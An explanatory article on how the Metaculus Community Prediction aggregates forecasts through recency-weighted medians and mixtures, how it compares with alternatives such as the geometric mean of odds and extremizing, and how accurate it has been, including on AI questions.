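# The Metaculus Community Prediction: how it combines forecasts and how far to trust it

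## How the Community Prediction is calculated

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, a public forecasting website that opened in 2015. Thousands of people use it to estimate the probability of future events, such as elections, epidemics and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. For each question, the site combines their forecasts into one public figure, the Community Prediction, which is usually what journalists mean when they cite Metaculus.

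The Community Prediction depends on the formula Metaculus uses to combine individual forecasts. On a betting market, trading sets the price, and traders with more money or more confidence can move it further. Metaculus has no betting or trading. Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* lists other reasons people take part, including yearly leaderboards, tournaments with cash prizes or medals, and the wish to be right and to add to a public resource.

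The simplest questions are binary, such as whether an event will happen by a given date, and forecasters answer them with a single probability. For questions about a number or a date, they draw a probability distribution built from up to five overlapping curves. For multiple-choice questions, they give a probability for each option.

A question ends with its resolution, the official ruling on how it turned out. Only the site's administrators can issue one, using criteria written in advance, but sometimes the criteria don't settle the outcome. Metaculus describes in its FAQ a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. No source could establish the count, so the administrators ruled the question "Ambiguous". Another question, on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, never defined "ignition". Nobody receives a score on such questions, and any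 measure of accuracy has to leave them out.

The usual measure of accuracy for binary questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, and someone who is off by 0.3 every time scores 0.09. Metaculus ranks its forecasters by a different family of scores, based on the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened.

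### The rule for binary questions

Metaculus sets out the calculation in its FAQ. For a yes-or-no question it goes like this:

1. Keep only each person's most recent forecast, and drop it if the person has withdrawn it. What remains are the standing forecasts.
2. Number the standing forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (N).
3. Give the n-th forecast a weight of e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
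4. Sort the forecasts by size and add up their weights from the bottom. The forecast at which the running total reaches half of the whole is the weighted median, and that is the Community Prediction.

Suppose five people have forecast 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70%, in that order.

| Forecast | Place in time | Weight | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1 (oldest) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
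| 40% | 3 | 5.7 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 4 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| 70% | 5 (newest) | 9.4 | 29.2 |

The running total of the weights passes 14.6, half of 29.2, at the 60% forecast, so the Community Prediction is 60%. The unweighted median is 40%. If the five people had forecast in the opposite order, with 70% the oldest forecast and 20% the newest, the Community Prediction would be 30%. The order matters much less in a large crowd whose earlier and later forecasters broadly agree.

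The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. Metaculus calls the aggregate "time-weighted", which is a little loose, because five forecasts made in one afternoon get the same weights as five made over five years. If everyone stops updating, the Community Prediction stays the same even if circumstances have changed.

### How many people it takes to move the number

Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with N forecasters, about √N of them have to forecast or update before the Community Prediction changes substantially. The reason is the square root in the exponent of the weighting formula. For the forecast k places before the newest, the square root of the place number is lower by about k/(2√N), so its weight is about e^(−k/(2√N)) times that of the newest. The weight halves when k is 2 ln 2 × √N, or about 1.4√N. In a large crowd, roughly that many of the newest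 forecasts together hold half the total weight.

For crowds of realistic size, the exact figure is somewhat lower. With 100 standing forecasts, the newest 12 hold 49.8% of the weight. With 1,000, the newest 42 or so hold half. The oldest 50 of 100 forecasts hold less than 4% of the weight, so removing them would hardly change the Community Prediction.

The newest five of 100 forecasts hold about a quarter of the weight. If those five forecasters all revise sharply upward, the Community Prediction rises to roughly the 66th percentile, by weight, of everyone else's forecasts. A single new forecast holds 5.4% of the weight, compared with 1% under equal weighting, but it can move the median only as far as the next few forecasts. Metaculus wanted a compromise that would respond to big shifts in opinion and still be fairly insensitive to outliers.

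The number of forecasters displayed on a question overstates the effective sample size, because the forecasts are weighted unequally. A standard way to calculate that size is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of their squares. By that measure, 100 forecasts with these weights are equivalent to about 34 equally weighted ones.

The FAQ's example of forecast withdrawal doesn't match the e^√n weights. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, and the Community Prediction is 70%. Later, only Alex's 80% and Cedar's 20% remain, and the Community Prediction is 50%. Both results are unweighted medians. Under the e^√n weights, the newer of two forecasts always has more than half the total weight, so the second result should be 20%, because Cedar forecast after Alex. Either the example leaves out the weights for simplicity, or the site drops them when only two forecasts remain, an exception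 the FAQ doesn't mention. The discrepancy matters little because the questions people cite have far more than two forecasters.

### Dates, quantities and lists of options

Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction differently for each question type. According to its analysis of a spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, it uses a median for binary questions, a normalized median for multiple choice, and an average of the distributions for numeric questions. On the live site, all of these are weighted by recency. The FAQ's short summary describes the Community Prediction as a recency-weighted median, which is right for binary questions but not for numeric and date questions.

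"Normalized" means the site takes the median for each option separately and then rescales the medians to add up to 100%. Suppose three people with equal weight split their probability over three options as 50/30/20, 20/60/20 and 30/20/50. The medians are 30, 30 and 20, which add up to 80, so rescaling turns them into 37.5, 37.5 and 25. Metaculus doesn't rescale the medians in question groups, where several binary questions share a page, so they can add up to more or less than 100% even when only one of the outcomes can happen.

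For dates and quantities, each forecaster's distribution can be written as a curve F(x), the probability that the answer is at or below x. The Community Prediction is a weighted average of these curves, which statisticians call a mixture. To get its value at each x, Metaculus multiplies each forecaster's F(x) by their recency weight, adds the results, and divides by the total weight. The median that Metaculus displays is the x at which the mixture reaches 50%, and the quartiles are where it reaches 25% and 75%.

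So the displayed median and quartiles describe the weighted mixture of forecasts, not the median of individual best guesses or a typical forecaster's range. For example, on a question about the year of an invention, forecasters with 60% of the weight might spread their probability evenly over 2030 to 2040, while those with the other 40% spread theirs evenly over 2060 to 2100. The mixture would have its lower quartile in 2034, its median in 2038 and its upper quartile in 2075. No forecaster in this crowd has a range of 2034 to 2075. The range is wide mostly because the two groups disagree, but a reader who sees only the three numbers can't distinguish this from a crowd in which every member is unsure.

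The median of a divided crowd can also jump. If the early camp's share of the weight falls from 51% to 49%, the median moves from about 2040 to about 2061, although hardly anyone has changed their mind. Recency weighting makes this more likely, because a few new forecasters can shift the weight by a couple of percentage points. Real crowds usually put some probability between the two camps, which makes the jump less extreme, but small changes in weight can still move the median a lot wherever the mixture has little probability.

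Outliers also affect binary and date questions differently. On a binary question, forecasts of 1% and 10% have the same effect on a median of 40%. On a date question, a forecaster who puts a lot of probability on the far future always adds to the far tail of the mixture, in proportion to their weight. The displayed median is still fairly robust to this, but the upper quartile is much less so.

### What has changed over the years

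The weights seem to be old. Metaculus' earlier help pages already gave e^√n and described a weighted median for binary questions. The site's data feed is consistent with this. Before Metaculus rewrote the site in 2024, the feed carried both a weighted and an unweighted version of the Community Prediction. In *Updates to Metaculus API*, a staff member, christian, told programmers that the new feed would call the Community Prediction "recency_weighted". The old field names end in "v2", which hints at an earlier version of the calculation, but it is unclear from the names what that version was. The best guess is that the formula has stayed the same since at least the early 2020s, while the rules about whose forecasts enter it have changed a good deal.

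In old release notes, Metaculus announced that it would hide the Community Prediction until ten different people had forecast. Before that, one person forecasting ten times could reveal it. Metaculus still hides it from everyone for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones. Many tournament questions have a much longer hidden period.

Forecasters can also withdraw now. Withdrawing removes the forecast from the Community Prediction and stops the person's score from accumulating from then on, but doesn't change anything before that. Automatic withdrawal matters more for the aggregate. By default, Metaculus emails the forecaster a reminder, then removes the forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. Forecasters can change this percentage in their settings. The FAQ doesn't include a start date for either feature.

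Metaculus excludes bots from all its aggregates by default, which protects the Community Prediction from anyone who might run a hundred copies of one program. Excluding them probably discards more useful information than it used to. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with a team of Pro Forecasters, whom it hires for their record on the site. The bots lost by an average of 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, they had lost by an average of 20 points per question.

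The other big change is that outsiders can now check the calculation. Metaculus had long kept its code closed, partly because it worried that some forecasters would game the system. Turan (2024), the chief executive, wrote in June 2024 that the new scoring system had run for some time without trouble, and invited researchers to test their own aggregation methods on the site's data. Metaculus released the code on 7 October 2024, as christian (2024) announced in *Metaculus Is Open Source*. A month later it retired its second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which had weighted forecasters by their track records.

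### Copying the crowd

A formula like this works best when each new forecast adds information. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen's 2021 paper, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticized the incentives on forecasting sites. One complaint about Metaculus at the time was that its scoring rewarded people for copying the crowd, and that the copied forecasts made the Community Prediction slow to change.

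Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people by points. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that these points mixed a comparison with a fixed baseline and a comparison with other forecasters. Anyone who copies a good crowd forecast will beat a fixed baseline. On the scale Metaculus uses today, where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100, a forecast of 80% on an event that really has an 80% chance scores 28 on average. Someone who copies the crowd can collect such scores on hundreds of questions without doing any work.

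Because recent forecasts get more weight, a new forecast that copies the Community Prediction enters near the top of the weighting while repeating the existing number. In the earlier example with 100 forecasters, suppose news breaks and 12 well-informed people update. They would hold about half the weight if no one else updated. If 12 others copy the old Community Prediction over the same period, alternating with them, the informed 12 hold only about 38%, so the Community Prediction still moves, but less than it should.

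In November 2023 Metaculus replaced points with two separate scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and the site adds it up over all the questions a person answers, so forecasters can still raise their total by copying the crowd on many questions. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everybody else on the same question, and the scores of all participants sum to zero. Copying the crowd's median still usually earns a positive Peer score, because the comparison is with the average of the other forecasters' scores, which the median usually beats.

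For example, a sixth person who copies the Community Prediction of 60% from the five forecasts in the table above gets a Peer score of about +41 if the event happens and about −27 if it doesn't. If 60% is the right probability, the copier gains roughly 14 points on average, and the people who did their own thinking and ended up further from 60% lose those points.

Until March 2024, Metaculus scored its tournaments with the Relative score, which compared a forecast with the median of the others. Someone who copied that median scored about zero, which still earned a small share of the prize money. Metaculus then switched to Peer scores, which made copying more attractive in this respect.

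Metaculus acknowledges that people could get decent scores "by just copying the Community Prediction at all times", and presents the hidden periods as its remedy. When it planned its contests for bots, it also noted that a bot that merely copied the prediction "would do extremely well", and looked for questions where no such prediction was easy to find. The strongest version of the remedy is the spot score, which by default counts only the forecast standing when the Community Prediction first appears, before anyone can copy it. The bot tournaments use spot scores. Ordinary questions average a person's score over the whole time the question is open, and the Community Prediction is visible for most of that time.

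Automatic withdrawal addresses a related problem, forecasters who stop updating. It helps somewhat. If the oldest 50 of 100 forecasts expire, the site renumbers the remaining 50 from 1, and the newest eight then hold about half the weight, where it previously took the newest twelve. Withdrawal also makes elapsed time matter, which the weights alone don't do. But a forecaster who gets the reminder email can keep scoring by pressing a button to reaffirm. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* explains that the button makes a new prediction at the current value. Under the FAQ's numbering, an unchanged opinion then counts as the newest forecast and takes the largest weight. This is appropriate if the forecaster has looked at the evidence again, but a reflexive click slows the Community Prediction's response to new evidence, much as a copied forecast would.

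By default, a forecast lapses if the forecaster doesn't update it for 10% of the time the question is open. That is ten days for a question open for 100 days, and three years for one open for thirty years, as some questions about AGI might be.

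## Other ways of combining the same forecasts

The Community Prediction gives more weight to newer forecasts but no extra weight to experienced forecasters. On yes-or-no questions it takes a median, which is not affected by how far the other forecasts lie from the middle. Other formulas handle both points differently, and several people have tested them on Metaculus's past questions to see whether they would have done better.

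### The Metaculus Prediction

In June 2017, Metaculus launched an alternative to the Community Prediction, called the Metaculus Prediction. It used a proprietary model to adjust and weight each forecaster, and Metaculus disclosed only the outline. The model gave more weight to people with a higher reputation score, then extremized the combined probability, meaning it pushed it closer to 0 or 100%. New users started with a reputation of −0.5. Each time a question resolved, a user's score changed according to how many points they had earned compared with everyone else on it. Late forecasts earned few points, so joining a question near its end usually hurt a person's reputation, even if the forecast was good.

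The most favorable figures for the Metaculus Prediction come from *A Framework of Prediction Technologies*, the write-up of a summer project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute. It reported that the algorithm beat the community median by 24% on binary questions and 9% on numeric and date questions between 2015 and 2021.

The 24% is the gap between two average logarithmic scores, 0.519 and 0.419, over 885 binary questions. The 0.519 comes from what Metaculus called its "postdiction", a rerun of the algorithm that learned from all the other questions, including ones that resolved later, so nobody could have had those forecasts at the time. A percentage gap between logarithmic scores also depends on where the scale's zero is set, so it is a poor measure of accuracy.

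The forecasts that Metaculus actually produced did much less well. Their Brier score at resolution was 0.116, against 0.121 for the community median, an improvement of about 4%. That lead came from the early questions, some of which predate the algorithm. On questions from July 2018 onwards, the community median was slightly ahead at resolution (0.107 against 0.108) and further ahead on average over the whole time the questions were open (0.147 against 0.156). The Metaculus Prediction kept a lead of 3 to 5% on numeric and date questions.

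The Metaculus Prediction again did slightly better in later figures. For questions resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for it and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Vasco Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' Predictions Are Much Better Than Low-Information Priors*, reported scores of 0.122 and 0.127 over 1,735 questions, averaged over the time they were open. Those two scores are equivalent to missing by 34.9 and 35.6 percentage points on every forecast.

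The only large gap in Grilo's figures is on AI questions, where the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.160 and the Community Prediction 0.210. There were only 64 such questions, and seven from a single series account for a third of the gap. The gap may be real, but I don't expect it to stay that large.

Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and doesn't appear to have published a reason. Only weeks earlier, christian still listed it in the guide to the rewritten site's data feed. One guess is that a gain of about 0.005 didn't justify maintaining a second headline number with its own model. People can still look up the old values in the site's Aggregation Explorer.

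### The geometric mean of odds

A simpler alternative needs no track records. It works like this:

1. Turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p).
2. Multiply the odds of all N forecasters together and take the N-th root. Call the result O.
3. Turn O back into a probability, O/(1 + O).

The result is the geometric mean of odds. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call it the mean of log odds.

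Suppose three people forecast 50%, 50% and 99%. Their odds are 1, 1 and 99, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 4.6, which is a probability of 82%. The ordinary mean of the forecasts is 66% and the median is 50%. The two means differ this much because the 99% forecast is extreme. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, they typically differ by no more than 3 percentage points.

The researcher Jaime Sevilla argued for the geometric mean of odds in 2021, partly because it responds to people who have good reason to be very sure. If an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%. If the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, while the geometric mean of odds drops to 0.33%.

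Sevilla's more theoretical argument concerns new evidence. If all the forecasters agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, each of them multiplies their odds by the same factor. The geometric mean of the odds then changes by that factor too, so the group gets the same result whether it combines its forecasts before or after updating. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The ordinary mean of probabilities lacks it, but the median has it on yes-or-no questions, because multiplying everybody's odds by the same number leaves the same forecaster in the middle. The argument therefore counts against the ordinary mean but not against the Community Prediction.

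The empirical argument is stronger. In 2014 the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median, and an extremized version did best of all. Sevilla then ran a similar comparison on 899 resolved binary questions from Metaculus, with and without the site's recency weights. These are the Brier scores:

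| Aggregate | With recency weights | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from a 36% baseline | 0.106 | 0.120 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized from 50% | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 |

The Community Prediction is the recency-weighted median. Recency weighting improved the median's score by 0.013, and replacing the weighted median with the geometric mean of odds improved the score by a further 0.005, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice between a median and a mean. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.111, but on only 774 of the questions, so its score isn't quite comparable.

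The geometric mean's advantage also seems to have faded. In a similar analysis of only the 330 most recent questions, the geometric mean scored 0.090 and the median 0.091.

### Objections to averaging odds

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean. Its author pointed out later in the debate that averaging log odds gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities, and that the forecasters in the tests that favored log odds were underconfident. Any method that made the aggregate more extreme would have looked good on those data. Sevilla's table largely supports this. When each kind of mean is extremized by the amount that works best for it, the two score 0.111 and 0.112.

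The odds method also does badly when two sources contradict each other and one is wrong. Suppose one surveyor puts the chance that a house collapses tonight at 50%, and another puts it at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million, which suggests that it is safe to sleep there. The ordinary mean of their probabilities is 25%, which is the sensible answer if the uncertainty is about which surveyor to believe.

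Another advantage of the ordinary mean is that the averages still add up to 100% when there are more than two outcomes. Say three people each give 80% to a different one of three options and 10% to each of the others. Before rescaling, the odds method gives each option about 27%, for a total of about 80%, and the median gives each option 10%, for a total of 30%.

People usually defend the median because a careless or mischievous entry can hardly move it. The need for this protection depends on the crowd's size and how its forecasts are weighted. If nine people say 50% and a tenth enters 99.9%, the median stays at 50% and the geometric mean of odds rises to 67%. In a crowd of 100 with equal weights, one such entry would raise the geometric mean only to about 52%. Under Metaculus's recency weights, the same entry would raise it to 59% if it were the newest, so Metaculus has a good reason to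 use a median.

The drawback is that the median discards the same information when the outlying forecaster knows something. *Metaculus and medians* criticizes the median for this, using a 2022 question on how many people would catch monkeypox that year. The Community Prediction, the median of the combined distribution, was about 248,000 infections. The same distribution gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. Its mean, which would matter to someone planning a vaccine order, was about 1.7 million, about seven times the median.

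That mean depends heavily on the highest values, though. The 1.7 million figure leaves out the top 5% of the distribution, and including values up to the 99th percentile raises the mean to 4.7 million. Most forecasters had probably paid little attention to that part of their curves. If 5% of users enter numbers a hundred times too high, the mean rises about sixfold. *Metaculus and medians* suggests showing both figures on questions like this one, which seems right to me for quantities where rare, very large outcomes matter most.

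### Extremizing

The case for extremizing assumes that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone who had both pieces would multiply the two odds of 7 to 3 and get 84%.

The simplest form of extremizing raises the combined odds to a power d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, the 82% from the earlier example becomes 91%. A more careful version pushes the forecast away from a baseline other than 50%. If m is the mean of the log odds and b is the log odds of the baseline, the new log odds are b + d(m − b).

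The choice of baseline can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers a forecast. Suppose the combined forecast is 40% and d is 1.73, the value that the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived for large crowds. With a baseline of 50%, extremizing lowers the forecast to 33%. With a baseline of 36%, about the share of questions in Sevilla's test that resolved Yes, extremizing raises it to 43%.

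The software package MetaculR (2022) can calculate the baseline version for live Metaculus questions. Its documentation mistakenly gives m + b in the formula instead of m − b.

Neyman and Roughgarden's factor is useful because it comes from theory rather than from the questions being tested. They looked for the factor that does best in the worst case, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the last. Their proof covers estimates of quantities, and Sevilla extended the result to log odds by analogy. With a 50% baseline, this factor did as well on Metaculus data as one tuned in hindsight. The best score in the table, 0.106, uses the 36% baseline, which Sevilla took from the same questions, so part of that improvement also comes from hindsight.

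A fixed factor can stop fitting as the crowd changes. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years would overshoot later. One check repeatedly re-tuned the factor on the latest 100 questions and applied it to the ones that followed. Over roughly 200 questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from the plain geometric mean of odds and from the median.

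Extremizing is also less justified on a site where forecasters can see the combined forecast, because some of the private evidence has already spread among them by the time they answer.

Extremizing still seems to help with forecasts by AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, cites a case where Platt scaling improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one fitted number and adds another. Whether a crowd or a program needs such a correction depends on how underconfident it is at the time. I would want to see a correction improve scores on new questions before applying it to the Metaculus crowd's forecasts.

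### Using only the best forecasters

A Metaculus employee tested whether using only the best forecasters would improve predictions on binary questions. For each question, the employee ranked the participants by the reputation they had before it opened, took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and combined their forecasts with the site's usual recency-weighted median. The employee then compared the result with the full Community Prediction and with a median of everyone outside the selected group.

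The select groups almost never beat the full crowd on average. The best five forecasters did worse than even the crowd without them. Groups of 20 or more beat the remaining forecasters on questions with fewer than 200 participants, but with larger crowds the remaining forecasters always did better.

Removing the people with the lowest reputation scores made the aggregate slightly worse, possibly because of how the score works. Everyone starts below zero, so removing low scorers mostly removes newcomers, who aren't necessarily bad forecasters.

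The select forecasters may have been right when they forecast but out of date later, which would hurt their score because the test scored each aggregate over the whole life of a question. Out of 200 people, somebody will usually react to news within a day or two, but a group of ten may all have forecast in the first week and never returned. In that case the crowd does better because it is more up to date. Recency weights help the crowd by giving its newer forecasts more influence, but they can't help a group whose forecasts are all old.

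One reader proposed comparing forecasts only at moments when many people, including the select group, had recently updated. Without that restriction, the experiment can't separate skill from how recently people updated. It does show that picking a few names from the leaderboard and using whatever forecasts they have left on the site is a poor substitute for the Community Prediction. It is much weaker evidence about a small team paid to keep its forecasts current.

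Of the 1,033 questions in the test with at least 50 forecasters, only 175 had at least 200, and only 27 had at least 600. The Metaculus Prediction beat the full crowd in most of these comparisons, which suggests that past performance is useful for weighting forecasters, even if it is a poor reason to exclude them. Its advantage may have been smaller on questions with more forecasters.

### Kairosis

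The recency weights follow the same curve whether or not anything has happened. They discount old forecasts that are still good, even if opinion has been stable for a year, and they keep counting forecasts made before decisive news that broke an hour ago. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2025) tried to estimate when opinion last shifted and to set the weights accordingly.

Their method sorts the forecasts into five equal bins, from 0–20% up to 80–100%. It treats every point in the sequence as a possible moment of change and measures how well the counts in the bins fit two separate distributions, one before that point and one after. It combines this fit with a prior 10% chance of a change between any two consecutive forecasts to get a probability for each possible time of the last change. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the last change, and the aggregate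 is the weighted median.

For example, Metaculus asked in 2017 whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019. A burst of forecasts in early August 2017 moved the distribution upwards. Two months later, the method gave weights of 0.8 to 1 to forecasts made after the burst, and less than 0.25 to earlier ones. In a period without a visible shift, the weights decline smoothly with age.

Hassoun and colleagues tested the method on 650 Metaculus questions, at three points while each question was open. The method's average Brier score was 0.137. An unweighted median and a median of only the newest 20% of forecasts both scored 0.143, and a median with exponentially declining weights scored 0.151. The improvement over the unweighted median is small, but it appeared under every scoring rule they used.

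The test didn't include the e^√n weights, so it can't be used to judge whether kairosis beats the Community Prediction. The poor result for exponential weights is weak evidence at best on that question. Those weights fall by 10% with each step back in time, which puts half the total on the newest seven forecasts. For a question with 893 forecasts, the average in the test, Metaculus's formula would put half the weight on the newest 40 or so.

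The data also didn't identify forecasters, so Hassoun and colleagues couldn't discard a person's earlier forecasts once that person updated. The Community Prediction discards these before it applies any weights, so it would already have excluded some of the old forecasts that kairosis discounted. A direct comparison would need data that identify each person's latest forecast.

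## How accurate the Community Prediction has been

The Community Prediction is usually more accurate than the people whose forecasts go into it. Metaculus reports in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) that the Community Prediction has an average Peer score of 14.8 and ranks in the top ten of the site's leaderboard for every two-year period since 2016. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster earns 14.8 points by giving 58% to the right answer when everyone else gives it 50%.

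Because Peer scores are relative, the Brier score is a better guide to the size of the errors. Metaculus publishes it on a track-record page. In March 2023, the page showed a Brier score of 0.126 for the Community Prediction on resolved binary questions, averaged over the whole time each question was open. For the same questions, the score was 0.092 when only the forecast standing at resolution was counted.

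### When to measure a forecast

Forecasts tend to improve as the resolution date approaches, even if forecasters learn nothing except the date. Suppose a crowd gives an event a 30% chance of happening within a year, then lowers this steadily to zero as the year passes and the event doesn't happen. The crowd's Brier score is 0.073 a tenth of the way through the year, 0.030 on average, and zero at the end.

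Real questions show the same pattern. In April 2023 the Community Prediction scored 0.160 a tenth of the way through a question's life and 0.127 on average over the time it was open. Its accuracy on a newly opened question is probably closer to the first figure. By default, the track-record page showed the score at resolution, which makes the prediction look most accurate.

Scores at close and at resolution often come from the same forecast, because nobody can update after a question closes. A question that closes a year before its answer is known is a much harder test than one that stays open until then. Even the last forecast can be badly wrong. As of early 2023, the crowd's worst miss at resolution was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default.

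Forecasts based only on base rates would have been far less accurate than the Community Prediction. A rule that used only the share of earlier related questions that resolved Yes scored 0.247, about the same as answering 50% every time.

### Time horizon

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Charles Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, checked the Community Prediction's calibration on 798 resolved binary questions. The last column below is the score the same probabilities would have earned on average if perfectly calibrated.

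| Time left until resolution | Brier score | Expected if calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 year | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| 1 to 2 years | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| Over 2 years | 0.169 | 0.192 |

The Community Prediction is only a little less accurate when a question is further from resolving. Its actual scores are better than its expected scores because the crowd was underconfident. Moving its forecasts about 30% further from 50% would have improved them, but the 30% figure was calculated in hindsight from the same 798 questions, so it may not suit later ones.

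Dillon also found that calibration was very good within a year of resolution, but that events happened less often than the crowd expected when it forecast more than a year before resolution. This is compatible with underconfidence, because if events given a 20% chance happen 10% of the time, the forecasts are both too high and too close to 50%. Few questions had high forecasts more than a year ahead, so there is little evidence about those.

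There is even less evidence about accuracy on distant events. In March 2023, the average Metaculus question was due to resolve 27.6 years after publication, but only eight resolved questions had a forecast made five years before they resolved. The resolved questions are also a skewed sample, because a question about whether something will happen by 2050 can usually resolve early only if the answer is Yes. The Community Prediction's tendency to overestimate how likely events are may therefore be stronger than it looks.

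### Number of forecasters

Bigger crowds do somewhat better, mostly because very small ones do badly. In a follow-up for Rethink Priorities, *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Dillon scored the Community Prediction on 626 binary questions with horizons under a year, a quarter of the way through each. Doubling the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher.

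Popular questions might simply be easier, so Dillon also followed individual questions as their crowds grew. On 163 questions that ended up with 32 to 90 forecasters, the average score went like this:

| Forecasters so far | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Some of this improvement comes from news that arrived while the crowd was growing. Dillon concluded that a forecast from 10 people deserves nearly as much trust as one from 30.

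A later test drew random groups of different sizes from the forecasters on the same question, which avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones. Larger groups again did better. As groups grew, the variation between groups of the same size fell steeply at first, then leveled off at around 30 people. But small groups were more likely to miss the newest forecasts, so this test probably overstates the value of extra people.

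If later forecasters mostly copied the median, the forecasts should bunch together as the crowd grows. But in Dillon's data, the middle half of the forecasts spanned 21 percentage points with 8 forecasters and still spanned 21 with 32. There may be some copying throughout, but it doesn't seem to increase with crowd size.

Large movements in the Community Prediction are a better sign of inaccuracy than a small number of forecasters. Across 1,374 questions, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.26 with the amount of movement in the second half of a question's life, but only −0.08 with the number of forecasters. Large movements probably mean that surprising news keeps arriving.

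### Questions about AI

The track record looks much worse on AI. In March 2023 the track-record page showed a Brier score of 0.237 for the "Artificial intelligence" category, not far from the 0.25 you get from always answering 50%. In a wider count of 64 questions a few weeks later, the score was 0.210.

The two figures differ mainly because Metaculus files AI questions under several categories. The 0.237 covers one category, while the 0.210 also includes others, such as "AI and Machine Learning". By the time of the wider count, the first category held 46 of the 64 questions and averaged 0.234, so the other 18 must have averaged about 0.15, close to an ordinary Metaculus score.

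In 2023, Metaculus responded to the claim that its crowd was "near chance" on AI with its own study. The study covered 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 questions about dates or quantities, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on the binary questions. Metaculus objected that the 0.237 score came from a small subset of its AI questions, although most of them fell in that category by the later count.

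For dates and quantities, the study used the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average Brier score over every possible question of the form "Will the answer be at or below x?" The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a baseline that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. That is a 44% improvement, compared with 17% for binary questions. This baseline is easy to beat, especially if the question's author has set a very wide range. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the Community Prediction did as badly as the baseline less than 0.1% of the time.

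It is hard to say whether the poor binary score reflects harder questions or worse forecasting, though Metaculus suspected harder questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average on questions with a true probability between about 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming its crowd's average forecasts were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. So the score could come mostly from uncertain forecasts, with few confident mistakes.

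But a badly informed crowd will also be unsure, and other evidence suggests that this crowd could have done better. The old Metaculus Prediction, which was calculated from the same people's forecasts, scored 0.182 in the study. On one series of seven AI questions, all of which seem to have resolved No, the Community Prediction scored 0.203 and the simple base-rate rule scored 0.144. Forecasts on seven related questions can easily be wrong together, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

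The crowd's forecasts also improved less over time on AI questions. Its average score over each question's lifetime was 7% better than its score a tenth of the way through, compared with 21% better for all questions. The decisive news may have tended to come late, or forecasters may have been slow to use it. The best guess is that the AI questions were harder and the crowd also handled them somewhat worse, but 64 questions are too few to show how much each contributed.

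All of those questions had resolved by early 2023. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, leaders of AI companies, the general public and Todd himself against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Todd didn't score the Metaculus crowd, so the results are only indirect evidence about the Community Prediction.

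Almost everyone except the company leaders had expected slower progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

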